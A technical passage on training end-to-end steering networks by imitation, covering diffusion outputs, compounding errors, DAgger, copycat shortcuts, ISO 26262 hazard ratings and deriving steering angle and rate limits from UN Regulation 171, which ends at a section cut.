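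These losses cannot distinguish a wrong label from a rare correct one. If one driver in twenty swerves because of an object that is barely visible in the image, the median steering angle does not reflect the swerve. They also do not correct a wrong zero point, which shifts every label. At the parked trailer, where drivers split evenly between +4° and −4°, every output between the two has the same average absolute error, so driving straight on is still among the outputs with the lowest error.

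Handling the trailer requires an output that can represent several answers, as the 45 output units of Pomerleau's ALVINN could. A mixture density network outputs several bell curves, each with a weight. The version in *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (2026), which models human driving, needs two extra penalties in its loss, one to stop the network relying on a single curve and one to keep the curves apart. A diffusion model starts from random noise, as KE:SAI's planner does, and turns it into an action in several steps.

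Machado and Antonelo compared regression with diffusion in the driving simulator CARLA. When the input showed the planned route, regression completed an average of 83 percent of the test distance, measured in time steps, and diffusion completed all of it. Without the route, the network had to choose a direction at each junction, and plain diffusion did worse than regression on the training map, with a best average of 52 distance units compared with 125 for regression. A hybrid also trained on the squared error reached 305. On an unfamiliar map, diffusion reached 166, regression 71 and the hybrid 384. The comparison was small, with two trained networks per method on the training map and one on the unfamiliar map. Diffusion also took 320 milliseconds per command on their hardware, compared with 50 for regression. At 30 m/s, the car travels 9.6 m in that time instead of 1.5 m.

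*Multimodal Action Diffusion for Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Rodríguez-Vidal, Porres and colleagues, 2026) describes a faster version, which generates ten candidate commands for steering, throttle and brake in 19 milliseconds and carries out the one with the smallest average distance to the others. On the simulator benchmark Bench2Drive, this method had a driving score of 77.9 out of 100, compared with 70.1 for a single diffusion sample and 67.5 for the paper's regression network. Most of the gain over regression came from choosing among the candidates, which also discards isolated samples and so offers some protection against rare wrong actions in the data.

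Suppose five candidates at the trailer are 4.0°, 3.8°, 4.1°, −4.0° and −3.9°. Their average, 0.8°, steers the car into the trailer, while the rule picks 3.8°, which steers past it. Averaging did less harm in the closed-loop tests than this example suggests. On a smaller set of routes it scored 78.3, compared with 75.2 for a single sample and 82.9 for the selection rule, presumably because few of those scenes forced a choice between left and right. When a scene does force that choice, the rule follows the majority of ten random samples and draws new ones for every command. If drivers are evenly divided between the two sides, the rule can therefore switch sides as the car approaches, much as ALVINN's steering swung between the branches of a fork.

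## Preventing drift and copied steering

Careful drivers seldom stray from the middle of the lane, so recordings of their driving contain few examples of steering back to it. A network trained on these recordings therefore learns little about how to recover when it drifts. A network that receives past sensor readings can also learn to repeat the last steering angle instead of responding to the road. Either fault can occur even when the network's error on the recordings is very low.

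### How one error leads to the next

If the driver's position in the lane follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.15 m, only about one frame in 16,000 shows the car 0.6 m or more off centre, or roughly two frames per hour at ten frames a second. At 30 m/s, the surplus of 0.142° from the training example moves the car that far off centre in 1.2 seconds. The network then receives views that its training hardly covered, so its next error is likely to be larger. *An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) describes this cascade as the main difference between imitation learning and ordinary machine learning, where one wrong prediction has no effect on the next input.

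Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, put a limit on the damage. Let e be the average probability, per step, that the network chooses differently from the driver in the situations that the driver's own driving produces. A drive has T steps, and each step costs between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as possible). The proof, which *Global overview of Imitation Learning* (2018) works through, comes down to this:

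1. Until the network makes a mistake, the car is where the driver would have taken it, and the costs are the same.
2. The probability of at least one mistake by any given step is at most the sum of the error probabilities, T·e.
3. After a mistake, assume the worst, a cost of 1 at every remaining step.
4. The expected extra cost at each step is therefore at most T·e, and over T steps

extra cost ≤ T · (T·e) = T²·e

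At ten commands a second and one mistake in a thousand, the numbers of bad steps are as follows.

| Length of drive | If mistakes had no consequences (T·e) | If the car never recovers from its first mistake | Bound (T²·e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s (100 steps) | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 60 s (600 steps) | 0.6 | 149 | 360 |
| 100 s (1,000 steps) | 1 | 368 | 1,000 |

After 100 seconds the bound equals the number of steps and says nothing any more.

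The squared term comes from the third step of the proof, which rules out recovery, so Bagnell advises reading T as the time over which one mistake can still have effects. That may be much shorter than the drive. *Off-Policy Evaluation via Off-Policy Classification* (2019) shows that the bound shrinks to T·e if the drive is scored only once, at the end, as a success or a failure. This still allows a failure probability of up to 10 percent in ten seconds.

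A more awkward assumption is that the network can match the driver exactly. That makes sense for a choice between "left" and "right", but if the driver steers 0.258° and the network 0.259°, this counts as a mistake in the proof, so e is practically 1 for steering angles. Ignoring errors below, say, 0.05° does not solve the problem, because small errors also move the car. At 30 m/s, a steady error of 0.04° takes the centred example car to the lane marking in 2.8 seconds if nothing corrects it.

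Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that error can grow faster than the squared term suggests. In the systems they construct, disturbances die out by themselves and the expert is smooth and predictable, yet the error of any smooth, deterministic imitator grows exponentially with the length of the run. A car's offset from the lane centre can also grow exponentially. If, outside the recorded range, the network steers 0.1° away from the lane centre for each metre of offset, instead of towards it, the offset at 30 m/s soon doubles every 0.9 seconds.

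These are worst cases, and Simchowitz and colleagues do not claim that every car behaves this way. They also prove that plain imitation keeps the error under control if the expert's recordings are spread widely enough around the ideal path. Engineers can get that spread by shifting the images, disturbing the driver or letting the network drive.

### Shifted views with corrected labels

Bojarski and colleagues mounted three cameras behind the windscreen of their data-collection car. The left and right cameras show roughly what the centre camera would see if the car were further to one side. For other shifts and for all rotations, software warps the image from the nearest camera, treating everything below the horizon as flat ground and everything above it as infinitely far away. The software draws the size of each shift or rotation from a normal distribution with twice the standard deviation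 measured in human driving. It changes the steering label to one that would return the car to its proper position and direction within two seconds.

If the example car is 0.5 m too far to the left at 30 m/s, one such correction is to steer 0.086° to the right for one second and then the same angle to the left for the next. At 10 m/s the angle has to be 0.77°, nine times as much. DAVE-2's network had no speed input, so recordings made at different speeds would give it conflicting labels for the same shifted view.

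The method needs extra cameras and careful calibration, but nobody has to drive badly to collect the data, which makes it the safest of the remedies on a public road. Its weakness is that it assumes flat ground, which distorts cars, poles, trees and buildings more as the shift grows. Bojarski and colleagues say that this distortion causes no great trouble in training. The method is harder to apply when the controller uses a history of sensor frames, because the software has to shift every frame consistently. Shifting all frames by the same amount simulates a car driving parallel to the lane centre, so simulating drift requires a shift that grows from frame to frame.

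### Noise while the driver steers

Recorded examples of real recoveries come from disturbing the car while a person drives it. Software adds a small random offset to the driver's steering command before it reaches the front wheels, and the driver corrects the resulting drift. The recording labels each view with the driver's own command, without the offset.

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues prove in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) that disturbing part of the demonstrations in this way prevents errors from growing exponentially. The noise can have a fixed size and no particular direction, because the drift it causes exposes the errors that would otherwise build up. With enough noise, the approach did about as well on a simulated running robot as methods that repeatedly consult the expert, and it was more reliable than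 those methods on a simulated humanoid. The theory assumes that the expert recovers from small disturbances and that the controller knows the exact state of the system, and neither assumption fully holds for a camera network trained on a tired driver.

On the road, the size of the offset has to be chosen with safety in mind. At 30 m/s, an offset of 0.1° held for half a second gives the example car a sideways speed of 0.29 m/s. If the driver takes another second to react, the car ends up 0.36 m off its line, leaving 0.54 m of its 0.9 m margin. An offset of 1° would put it in the next lane. It is therefore safer to use a closed track or an empty road, and a device that caps the offset by speed. Offsets small enough to use in traffic produce only small recoveries.

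### DAgger: labels for the states the network reaches

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, let the network's own mistakes decide which situations to record. Their method, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), works in rounds:

1. A person drives, and engineers train a first network on the recording.
2. The network drives. At each step the person indicates how they would steer, and the software records this without carrying it out.
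3. Engineers add the new pairs to all the earlier ones and train a new network on the whole set.
4. They repeat the last two steps, then keep the network that does best in validation.

If the network steers too close to the edge of the road, the next round of training includes that view and the correct steering to return from it. Ross and colleagues replace the older bound, T²·e, with u·T·e, where e is now the error in the situations the network itself reaches, and u is the most bad steps that one wrong step can add if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert needs two seconds, or 20 steps, to recover, u is at most about 20. A one-minute drive (600 steps) with e = 0.001 then has at most about 12 bad steps, compared with 360 under the older bound.

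DAgger was tested on a racing game in which a kart moves at constant speed on a track that floats in space. The controller applied a linear formula to images of 25 by 19 pixels, five times a second. Imitating a person's laps failed however many were recorded, with three to four falls per lap according to Bagnell, because the laps were nearly identical and contained no recoveries. DAgger used one lap of about 1,000 labelled steps per round. The kart almost never fell after five rounds, and it never fell after 15 rounds, or 50 minutes of labelled driving.

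The theory favours DAgger less clearly than this result suggests. If even the expert cannot recover, for example because the car has already left the road, u grows to T and DAgger loses its advantage. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that, in the worst case, asking the expert again does not improve on plain imitation. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) adds that the guarantee for a DAgger-type method can even be weaker than the one for imitation with the log loss (the cross-entropy of a classifier). Both results concern the worst case, but a driver who is 0.5 m off centre can normally recover, and this situation favours DAgger.

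The practical objection is stronger. On a real car, the person has to turn a wheel that has no effect and judge the right angle without feeling the result, while a partly trained network steers the car towards the lane marking. A safety driver has to intervene early, before the situations the method is meant to collect can develop. Ross and colleagues let the expert control a share of the steps that shrinks each round, but switching control at random several times a second is hardly feasible at 30 m/s. Takeovers from cars in service, like those Ren and colleagues collected, are the nearest equivalent on public roads. They record what the driver did in a situation the system had reached, but only from the moment the driver intervened.

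A simulator removes the danger and can replace the person with software. *DriveZero* (Wang, 2026) turns recorded drives into interactive scenes in which a teacher network practises by reinforcement learning, using information that a camera would not supply. A second network, which drives from camera images, then learns to imitate the teacher's paths. Engineers can give the teacher goals that the original driver never had, to produce manoeuvres missing from the recordings. The camera network can still drift because it learns by imitation, but Wang reports leading results on HUGSIM, a closed-loop benchmark, without any human paths as targets. NVIDIA's AlpaGym software continues training an imitation network in simulation without a teacher, scoring it on the consequences of its own commands. Both approaches depend on how closely the simulated images and tyres match real ones.

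### Copying the last steering angle

Bagnell also describes a small aircraft that learned with DAgger to fly through a forest almost as well as a human pilot. In many of its crashes, it dodged a tree, lost sight of it, and then hit it sideways while avoiding another. He sees memory as the best hope for such controllers, but memory also makes a different failure possible.

In a 30-second recording at ten frames a second, the example car drives straight for 9 seconds, turns into the 600 m bend over one second, holds an angle of 0.258° for 10 seconds, straightens over one second and drives straight for another 9. The angle changes in only 20 of the 300 frames, by 0.026° each time. A network that outputs the previous angle therefore has a root mean square error of only 0.007°. A network that estimates the angle from the road with a typical error of 0.03° drives well, but its error is four times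 as large.

When the copying network drives the car, its history contains only its own commands, not a driver's. It starts out steering straight, so it continues straight and crosses the outer marking 1.6 seconds after the bend begins. It also repeats its own errors, so a stray output of 0.05° on a straight road takes the car to the marking in 2.5 seconds.

A network can copy the last steering angle without receiving it as an input. At 30 m/s, an angle of 0.258° turns the car by 0.29° between two frames, which moves the distant scenery almost six pixels in a camera with 20 pixels per degree. The network can infer the last angle from that shift more easily than it can infer the next angle from a faint lane marking.

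*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) named the copycat problem and proposed two conditions for it: the expert's successive actions are strongly correlated, and the observation history makes the previous action easy to recover. Motorway steering meets both conditions. The paper cites earlier reports that networks given a history sometimes performed worse than networks given a single frame. *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021) gives the clearest example, a car waiting at a red light. A network that repeats the last throttle command makes only one error in the recording, when the light turns green, but it never moves off when it drives the car itself.

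Copying is a form of causal confusion, in which a network mistakes something that accompanies the driver's action for the cause of that action. For example, a network that can see the dashboard may learn to brake when the brake indicator lights up. The extra input then lowers the network's error on the recordings but makes its driving worse. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2024) found a related weakness in nuScenes, a widely used set of recordings. The driving in it is so simple that networks trained on it make too little use of their camera input.

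### Making copying unprofitable

The 2020 paper used adversarial training, which penalizes the steering network if the previous action can be predicted from its internal features. Removing all information about that action would go too far, because in a steady bend the previous steering angle is also the correct one. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022) instead changed the network's structure so that it cannot base its steering on the previous action.

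Simpler measures remain in use. *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025) describes two. One hides the car's past positions in half of the training examples, so that the network has to find other cues. The other penalises the network when past actions leak into its features. Training only on frames in which the steering angle changes also helps. In the 30-second recording, using only the 20 such frames would raise the copying network's error from 0.007° to 0.026°, close to that of the network that reads the road. The selection rule of Zimmerlin and colleagues, which keeps frames where the correct output changes, should therefore discourage copying as well as reduce the amount of training data.

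KE:SAI's open recipe controls the order in which the network receives its inputs. Its copying problem is with speed, because most recorded driving is steady. A network that assumes the current speed will continue is nearly always right, but it brakes too late when the car ahead slows down. A second shortcut affects the steering directly. When given target points 40, 60 and 80 m ahead on the planned route, the network tends to steer towards them even when they lie off the road. For the example car at 30 m/s, following a point 40 m ahead that is 1 m out of place adds 0.19° of steering and 1.1 m/s² of lateral acceleration.

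KE:SAI trains in three stages. The network first learns to recognise the road and other vehicles, without speed or target points as inputs. It then learns to plan a path with speed as an added input. In the last stage it also receives target points, while its image-processing part stays fixed. Training drops each point with a probability of 91 percent, so three-quarters of the examples have none. With the same computing budget, this order worked better than supplying the points from the start. The finding supports withholding an input that the network might rely on too heavily, though it concerns target points rather than past steering.

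Giving a network its past commands is not always harmful. *METDrive* (2024) feeds its network a record of past steering, throttle and rotation, and adds a loss that keeps successive predicted paths consistent. It reports better closed-loop scores in the CARLA simulator than other recent methods. But this consistency prolongs a wrong path as well as smoothing a good one, so better results on recorded driving alone don't justify including past commands.

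### How much history to give

The steering network needs past frames mainly to estimate how fast the car is moving across the lane. If each frame shows the lane position with an error of 5 cm, two frames 0.1 seconds apart give the sideways speed with an error of 0.7 m/s, which is too large to reveal a drift of 0.3 m/s. Frames one second apart, the spacing that KE:SAI uses, reduce the error to 0.07 m/s.

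The wider spacing also makes copying less useful, because the shift between the frames now reveals only the average angle over the last second. A network that copied this average would have a root mean square error of 0.029° on the 30-second recording instead of 0.007°, no better than the network that steers by the road. On a longer, steadier drive, copying would again give the lower error. A sensible starting set of inputs is the current frame, one frame from about a second earlier and the speed, without past steering angles. More frames are worth adding if they improve closed-loop driving.

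Engineers can check for copying with tests that separate the last angle from the road.

| Test | A network that copies | A network that reads the road |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the output with the driver's present and previous angles | Closer to the previous one | Closer to the present one |
| Score only the frames in which the driver's angle changes | Error rises sharply | Error changes little |
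| Combine a present image of a bend with past frames from a straight road | Continues nearly straight | Turns into the bend |
| Start a closed-loop run with a surplus of 0.05° | Keeps the surplus | Steers back |

The spliced history in the third test is unfamiliar input, so it can cause errors even in a network that does not copy its past steering. The closed-loop run is the most direct test for copying, and it is more informative if the team also trains a single-frame network on the same recordings. If the network with the history has lower error on the recordings but leaves its lane more often when driving, copying is the likely reason.

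## Setting the limits of a safe steering command

Even a well-trained network sometimes outputs a wrong steering angle, so engineers need a rule that separates acceptable commands from dangerous ones. Software has to apply this rule many times a second, so the rule must be an inequality in quantities the car can measure. To derive it, engineers start with the accidents that wrong steering can cause.

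### Rating the hazards

ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, rates every hazard by severity, exposure and controllability. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and describes how often the car is in a situation where the failure would be dangerous. Controllability runs from C0 to C3, where C3 means the people involved would find it difficult or impossible to avoid the harm.

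Together, the three classes determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, where D requires the most rigorous development and testing. The standard lists the levels in a table, which is equivalent to adding the three class numbers when each is at least 1. A sum of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. A sum below 7 requires only ordinary quality management.

In *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System*, Becker, Yount and colleagues (2018) applied this method for NHTSA, the US road safety agency. They listed 24 functions of a generic lane-centring system and asked what would happen if each one was missing, too strong, too weak, intermittent, in the wrong direction, unrequested or stuck. This gave 153 malfunctions, of which 113 could lead to a hazard. For the function that computes the steering correction, all seven kinds of malfunction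 were hazardous.

A learned controller can produce several of these malfunctions even when no part is broken. A network trained on noisy images steers too weakly, one trained on biased labels steers when it should not, and one that copies its last angle stays stuck at that angle. The study covers only electrical and electronic failures, but leaving the lane is just as dangerous when the network causes it.

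The ratings depend on whether a driver is watching the road. At automation Levels 1 and 2, the driver has to watch all the time. At Level 3, the driver only has to be ready to take over. At Levels 4 and 5, the car can drive without a driver, though at Level 4 only under certain conditions. Becker and colleagues divided Level 2 into two parts because some drivers stop paying attention.

| Hazard | Level 1, and Level 2 with an engaged driver | Level 2 with a disengaged driver, and Levels 3 to 5 |
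|---|---|---|
| Too little steering takes the car out of its lane | B | D |
| Too much steering takes the car out of its lane | D | D |
| The system switches off unexpectedly | B | D |
| Control passes badly between driver and system | B | D (at Levels 4 and 5, only if a person can take over) |
| The system obstructs other vehicle systems | B | D |

One of the study's worked cases applies to the example car at 30 m/s. A car travelling at 100 to 130 km/h on a divided road steers too little, the driver is not engaged, and the car hits a rigid object beside the road. The case is rated S3 for severity, E4 for exposure and C3 for controllability, which add up to 10 and give ASIL D.

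With an engaged driver, only excessive steering is still rated D. If severity and exposure stay at their highest classes, a B rating corresponds to "simply controllable" and a D rating to "difficult to control or uncontrollable". An attentive driver can add steering when the system provides too little, but has to steer against the system when it turns the wheels too far. The D rating is also based on the assumption that nothing limits the steering motor's torque. A limit on the command is meant to remove that assumption by keeping wrong steering weak and slow enough for an attentive driver to correct. It helps an inattentive driver much less.

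ISO's *Road vehicles — Steer-by-wire systems — System safety guidelines* (2026) covers manual driving in cars that have no mechanical link between the steering wheel and the front wheels. It also assigns a D rating to steering the driver did not command, and it gives loss of steering a D because the driver has no mechanical steering to fall back on. Its acceptance criterion is that the car can be kept in its lane after a fault. The rating depends on speed, and a car travelling at 10 km/h or less, with a suitable warning, counts as in a safe state.

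### The regulatory figures

UN Regulation No. 171 covers systems that assist with steering and speed while the driver remains responsible. The original 2024 text, published on EUR-Lex, limits lateral acceleration and lateral jerk for cars and vans. The manufacturer must state the maximum lateral acceleration at which the system can keep the car in its lane, and this value may not exceed 3 m/s² (2.5 m/s² for buses and heavier goods vehicles). The lateral jerk that the system generates, averaged over half a second, may not exceed 5 m/s³.

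Only the jerk figure directly limits what the system does. The acceleration figure sets the maximum at which the system has to hold its lane. Using it as a limit on every command is an engineering choice, and a reasonable one, because a system has little reason to steer harder than it was designed to. The regulation also requires that the driver can control everything the system does, including the effects of a failure, with allowance for the driver's reaction time. Limiting the steering output is the first strategy it suggests.

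The regulation is changing quickly. The United Nations (2025) declared amendments binding from 26 September 2025. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024), an entry on a website that tracks vehicle rules, summarises them as provisions for manoeuvres that the system starts itself and for driving without requests to hold the wheel. The summary mentions no new acceleration or jerk limits. A further series went to a vote in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026). Manufacturers therefore need to check both figures against the version under which they seek approval. At a meeting in January 2026, China's representative asked whether there was evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough. The task force's chair replied that each new series adds uses and does not fix safety deficiencies, and the working party's chair said the working party would welcome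 safety data.

The acceleration figure has also been negotiated under the older UN Regulation No. 79, on steering equipment. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* (2020) describes a proposal to allow 4 m/s² up to 60 km/h, falling steadily to 3 m/s² at 80 km/h, provided there was no heavy rain and the air was warmer than 4 °C. The working party remained divided on the proposals that year. Supplements that took effect in September 2025 updated Regulation 79 to fit Regulation 171.

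### From acceleration and jerk to steering angles

In the bicycle model, the lateral acceleration is v² · tan(δ)/L, where v is the speed, δ the steering angle and L the wheelbase. Requiring it to stay at or below a maximum a_max, to the left or the right, and solving for the angle gives

|δ| ≤ arctan(L · a_max / v²)

The rate limit follows from the same expression. Lateral jerk is the rate at which lateral acceleration changes. At a steady speed and small angles, it equals v²/L times the rate at which the angle changes, in radians per second. With a maximum jerk j_max, the limit is

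rate of change of δ ≤ L · j_max / v²

For the example car, 3 m/s² and 5 m/s³ give these limits:

| Speed | Largest steering angle | The same at the steering wheel | Fastest change of the steering angle, near straight ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 18° | 269° | 31° per second |
| 10 m/s | 4.6° | 69° | 7.7° per second |
| 20 m/s | 1.2° | 17° | 1.9° per second |
| 30 m/s | 0.52° | 7.7° | 0.86° per second |

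The steering limit has to vary with speed. If the 0.52° allowed at 30 m/s applied at every speed, the car's turning radius would always be at least 300 m, too wide for a street corner. Below about 12 km/h, the limit exceeds 34°, which is about as far as front wheels usually turn, so it no longer restricts the steering.

At 30 m/s, the 600 m bend needs only half the steering angle that the limit allows. The car cannot follow a bend tighter than 300 m at that speed without exceeding 3 m/s² of lateral acceleration, so it has to slow down first. Regulation 171 requires systems to be able to adapt their speed to the road's curvature.

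With these figures, the steering takes 0.6 seconds to go from straight ahead to the angle limit at any speed. At 30 m/s, software that updates the command 100 times a second may change the angle by at most 0.0086° per update. Changing speed in a bend also produces lateral jerk, even if the steering doesn't move. A car that accelerates at 2 m/s² while cornering at 3 m/s² generates 0.4 m/s³ of lateral jerk at 30 m/s but 2.4 m/s³ at 5 m/s, almost half the allowance.

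### Corrections for tyre slip and grip

Most cars understeer, turning less sharply at speed than the bicycle model predicts. With the illustrative slip factor used earlier, the example car needs 1.9 times the predicted steering angle at 30 m/s. The uncorrected limit of 0.52° would produce only 1.6 m/s² of lateral acceleration, barely enough for the 600 m bend. The simple formula is therefore conservative for an understeering car, but it can be too strict for the car to take ordinary bends.

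Multiplying the steering limit by 1.9 raises it to 0.98° and restores the full 3 m/s² of lateral acceleration. But if different tyres or a different load mean that the car needs only 1.3 times the angle, 0.98° produces 4.4 m/s². A team that is unsure of the slip factor should use the smallest plausible correction.

Tyre grip separately limits the steering command. Polack and colleagues trust the bicycle model up to half of the acceleration that friction allows, and 3 m/s² is well within that range on dry asphalt. On packed snow with an assumed friction coefficient of 0.2, the tyres can provide only 2 m/s² in total, so a command at the 3 m/s² limit would make the front wheels slide. To stay within half of the available grip, or 1 m/s², the example car has to slow to 24 m/s in the 600 m bend.

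The maximum acceleration in the formula should therefore be the smaller of 3 m/s² and half the acceleration that the road's grip allows. But a car can hardly measure grip while it is driving gently. Regulation 171 allows for a car failing to reach the stated acceleration in bad weather, on different tyres or on a sideways slope, but it does not permit the system to switch off or change its control strategy unreasonably in those conditions.

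### About one second to the lane line

A command can stay within both limits and still take the car out of its lane. In a 3.5 m lane, a centred car 1.8 m wide has 0.85 m on each side. Suppose the network wrongly steers left on a straight road, as fast and as far as the limits allow. In the first 0.6 seconds, the lateral acceleration rises to 3 m/s², and the car moves 0.18 m sideways and reaches a sideways speed of 0.9 m/s. The acceleration then stays constant, and the car covers the remaining 0.67 m in another 0.43 seconds, so it reaches the line 1.03 seconds after the error begins.

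This time is nearly the same at every speed because the limits apply to acceleration, not the steering angle. The calculation follows the rear axle, but at 30 m/s the front corner of the car reaches the line about 0.1 seconds earlier.

comma.ai uses a similar calculation for openpilot. Its documentation page *Safety* requires that the car never changes its path too quickly for the driver to react safely. According to the page, the limits in ISO 11270 and ISO 15622 "translate to 0.9 seconds of maximum actuation" for a sideways deviation of 1 m. It does not show the calculation, and the two obvious ones give different results. A constant 3 m/s² moves the car 1 m in 0.82 seconds, and a start limited to 5 m/s³ of jerk takes 1.10 seconds.

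The half-second average in Regulation 171 may explain this. A limit of 5 m/s³ on average jerk over half a second allows the acceleration to rise by 2.5 m/s² in that time, even all at once. In the fastest permitted departure, the acceleration jumps to 2.5 m/s² immediately and to 3 m/s² half a second later.

| Assumption | Time to move 0.85 m | Time to move 1 m |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s² from the first instant | 0.75 s | 0.82 s |
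| Jerk averages at most 5 m/s³ over any half second | 0.81 s | 0.88 s |
| Jerk never exceeds 5 m/s³ | 1.03 s | 1.10 s |

The middle row is the best match of the three, since it rounds to comma.ai's 0.9 seconds. The match could be a coincidence, though, and this explanation would require the ISO limits to use the same kind of average. For a designer, the difference between the last two rows matters more than the origin of the figure. No motor can move the wheels instantly, but at 30 m/s, reaching 2.5 m/s² requires turning the road wheels only 0.43°. A motor that turns the steering wheel at 64° per second does this in a tenth of a second. Software that checks only the average jerk can therefore leave the driver about 0.2 seconds less time than software that limits the jerk at every update.

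Whether one second is enough depends on the driver. Becker and colleagues cite a study in which disengaged drivers took about 0.7 seconds to start steering after a sound or vibration warned them. By then, the example car has moved 0.29 m and is drifting at 1.2 m/s. If the driver instantly steers the other way at 3 m/s², the car stays in its lane with about 0.3 m to spare. If turning the wheel takes 0.3 seconds, the car crosses the line by about 0.1 m before it comes back. A network that is wrong may also give no warning, so the driver first has to notice the drift. In other studies that Becker and colleagues cite, drivers took around 10 seconds to return their attention to the road.

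Tightening the acceleration limit would not gain much time. Raising it to 4 m/s², as in the 2020 proposal, shortens the time to the line by only 0.02 seconds, because the jerk limit governs most of the first second. Lowering it to 1.5 m/s², which the 600 m bend requires, extends the time to 1.2 seconds. Extending it to two seconds would require a limit below 0.5 m/s², too low for the car to follow that bend at 30 m/s. Any limit that lets the car follow ordinary bends therefore also allows steering that takes it out of its lane on a straight road.

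These limits also do nothing about too little steering, because an angle of zero satisfies them even in the 600 m bend.

### Limits that depend on the lane and on obstacles

A limit that accounts for the lane has to cover both the movement caused by a wrong command and the distance needed to stop that movement. Let d be the free distance between the side of the car and the lane line, and u the speed at which the car is already drifting towards it. The command adds a sideways acceleration a towards the line. It lasts for a time T until something corrects it, and the correction steers the car back with an acceleration b. During T the car moves u·T + ½·a·T² and reaches a sideways speed of u + a·T. Stopping that takes a further (u + a·T)²/(2b). The car stays in its lane if

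u·T + ½·a·T² + (u + a·T)² / (2b) ≤ d

In a bend, only movement relative to the lane matters, so a = v² · (tan(δ)/L − κ), where κ is the curvature of the road. The inequality for the left line takes left as positive, and reversing the signs gives the inequality for the right line.

For the example car at 30 m/s, centred on a straight road with 0.85 m on each side and able to steer back at 3 m/s², the result depends strongly on T:

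| Time until something corrects the command | Largest acceleration towards the line | Largest steering angle |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 s | 2.1 m/s² | 0.35° |
| 1 s | 1.2 m/s² | 0.21° |
| 2 s | 0.38 m/s² | 0.065° |
| 10 s | 0.017 m/s² | 0.003° |

The last row shows that the system can't rely on a distracted driver to correct the steering, because no car can follow its lane with angles that small. If software on the car checks the command and can correct it within 0.2 seconds, the lane rule allows the centred car the full 3 m/s². The rule becomes strict only when the car is already close to leaving its lane. For example, a car that is 0.4 m from the line and drifting towards it at 1 m/s may add no more than about 0.4 m/s² in that direction.

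The lane rule also rejects commands that steer too little. In a 600 m bend to the left, with T at one second and a total limit of 3 m/s², it allows angles between about 0.08° and 0.48°, so zero is no longer acceptable. Following the bend takes 0.258°. The range is not centred on that angle because the car already uses half of its 3 m/s² to follow the bend, which leaves less for steering back from the outer line. The same inequality can serve as a penalty in training.

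Obstacles ahead call for a minimum amount of steering. If an obstacle is x metres ahead on a straight road and the car has to move w metres sideways to clear it, a steering angle held from now on is large enough if

tan(δ) ≥ 2 · L · w / x²

To pass on the other side, the car needs an equally large angle in the opposite direction. For the trailer that requires a shift of 1.9 m, the example car needs at least 0.16° when it is 60 m away and 0.37° at 40 m. Smaller angles in either direction, including zero, are dangerous. A speed-dependent limit allows one continuous range of angles, but this rule excludes the middle of the range, so software that corrects a command has to choose a side.

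The two kinds of limit can also conflict. At 30 m/s, a car closer than 34 m to the trailer can't clear it with any steering angle within the 3 m/s² limit, and the jerk limit raises that distance to 42 m. The car then has to brake, or the design has to permit harder steering in an emergency, which could surprise the driver. Regulation 171 requires the system both to stay controllable and to aim to avoid a collision that it detects.

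The lane rule provides much of the protection against collisions with vehicles alongside. Two centred cars in neighbouring 3.5 m lanes are 1.7 m apart, and they cannot touch if each stays inside its own lines. If the other car leaves its lane, the rule is no longer enough, and the controller needs that car's position and sideways speed. Regulation 171 requires "appropriate distances from other road users" but gives no number, so the manufacturer must choose and justify T, b and any extra margin.

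### What each kind of limit needs and whom it protects

| | Limits from the car's own motion | Limits from the lane and obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements | Speed and steering angle, with estimates of slip and grip | Lane lines, road curvature, sideways speed, and the positions and speeds of others |
| Effect of a typical error | Speed read 5 percent too low: 3.3 m/s² instead of 3 | Line placed 0.3 m too far away: the car can end up 0.3 m over it |
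| Who benefits | An attentive driver, who has about a second to react, and the people that driver can then avoid | Occupants and other road users, even if nobody is watching the road |
| What remains possible | Leaving the lane, too little steering, a collision within the limits | A collision with anything that the sensors miss or misplace |

Limits based on the car's own motion rely on simple sensors that glare and worn markings do not affect, so these limits still work when the camera fails. The lane and obstacle rules more directly prevent the car from leaving its lane or hitting something, but they often rely on the same camera images as the network. If the network steers left because it has mistaken a tar seam for the lane line, a check that uses the same line will approve the command. The rules are most useful with a second source for the lane's position, such as a map or lidar.

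Which kind of limit matters more depends on the driver's role. openpilot, which requires an alert driver, bases its actuator limits on the driver's ability to react. Without an attentive driver, the second before the car reaches the line is of little use, and Becker and colleagues rate every hazard D. New UN rules for cars that drive themselves, adopted on 24 June 2026, set no fixed performance figures, according to Mondaq's *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The manufacturer has to show, with simulation, track tests and road tests, that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. For such a car, limits of 3 m/s² and 5 m/s³ can still protect against skids and sudden swerves, but its safety case has to rest mainly on the lane and obstacle rules and the sensors they depend on.

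## Building the limits into training and into the network

Engineers can build a steering limit into the network's training or into its last layer. A training penalty for exceeding the limit is a soft constraint. The trained network will usually stay within the limit in situations like those in its training data, but an unfamiliar image can still produce an angle beyond it. A last layer with a bounded range is a hard constraint, which keeps the angle within the limit for every image. The hard constraints that protect the car best also depend most on its sensors.

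### Rules at the edge of the road

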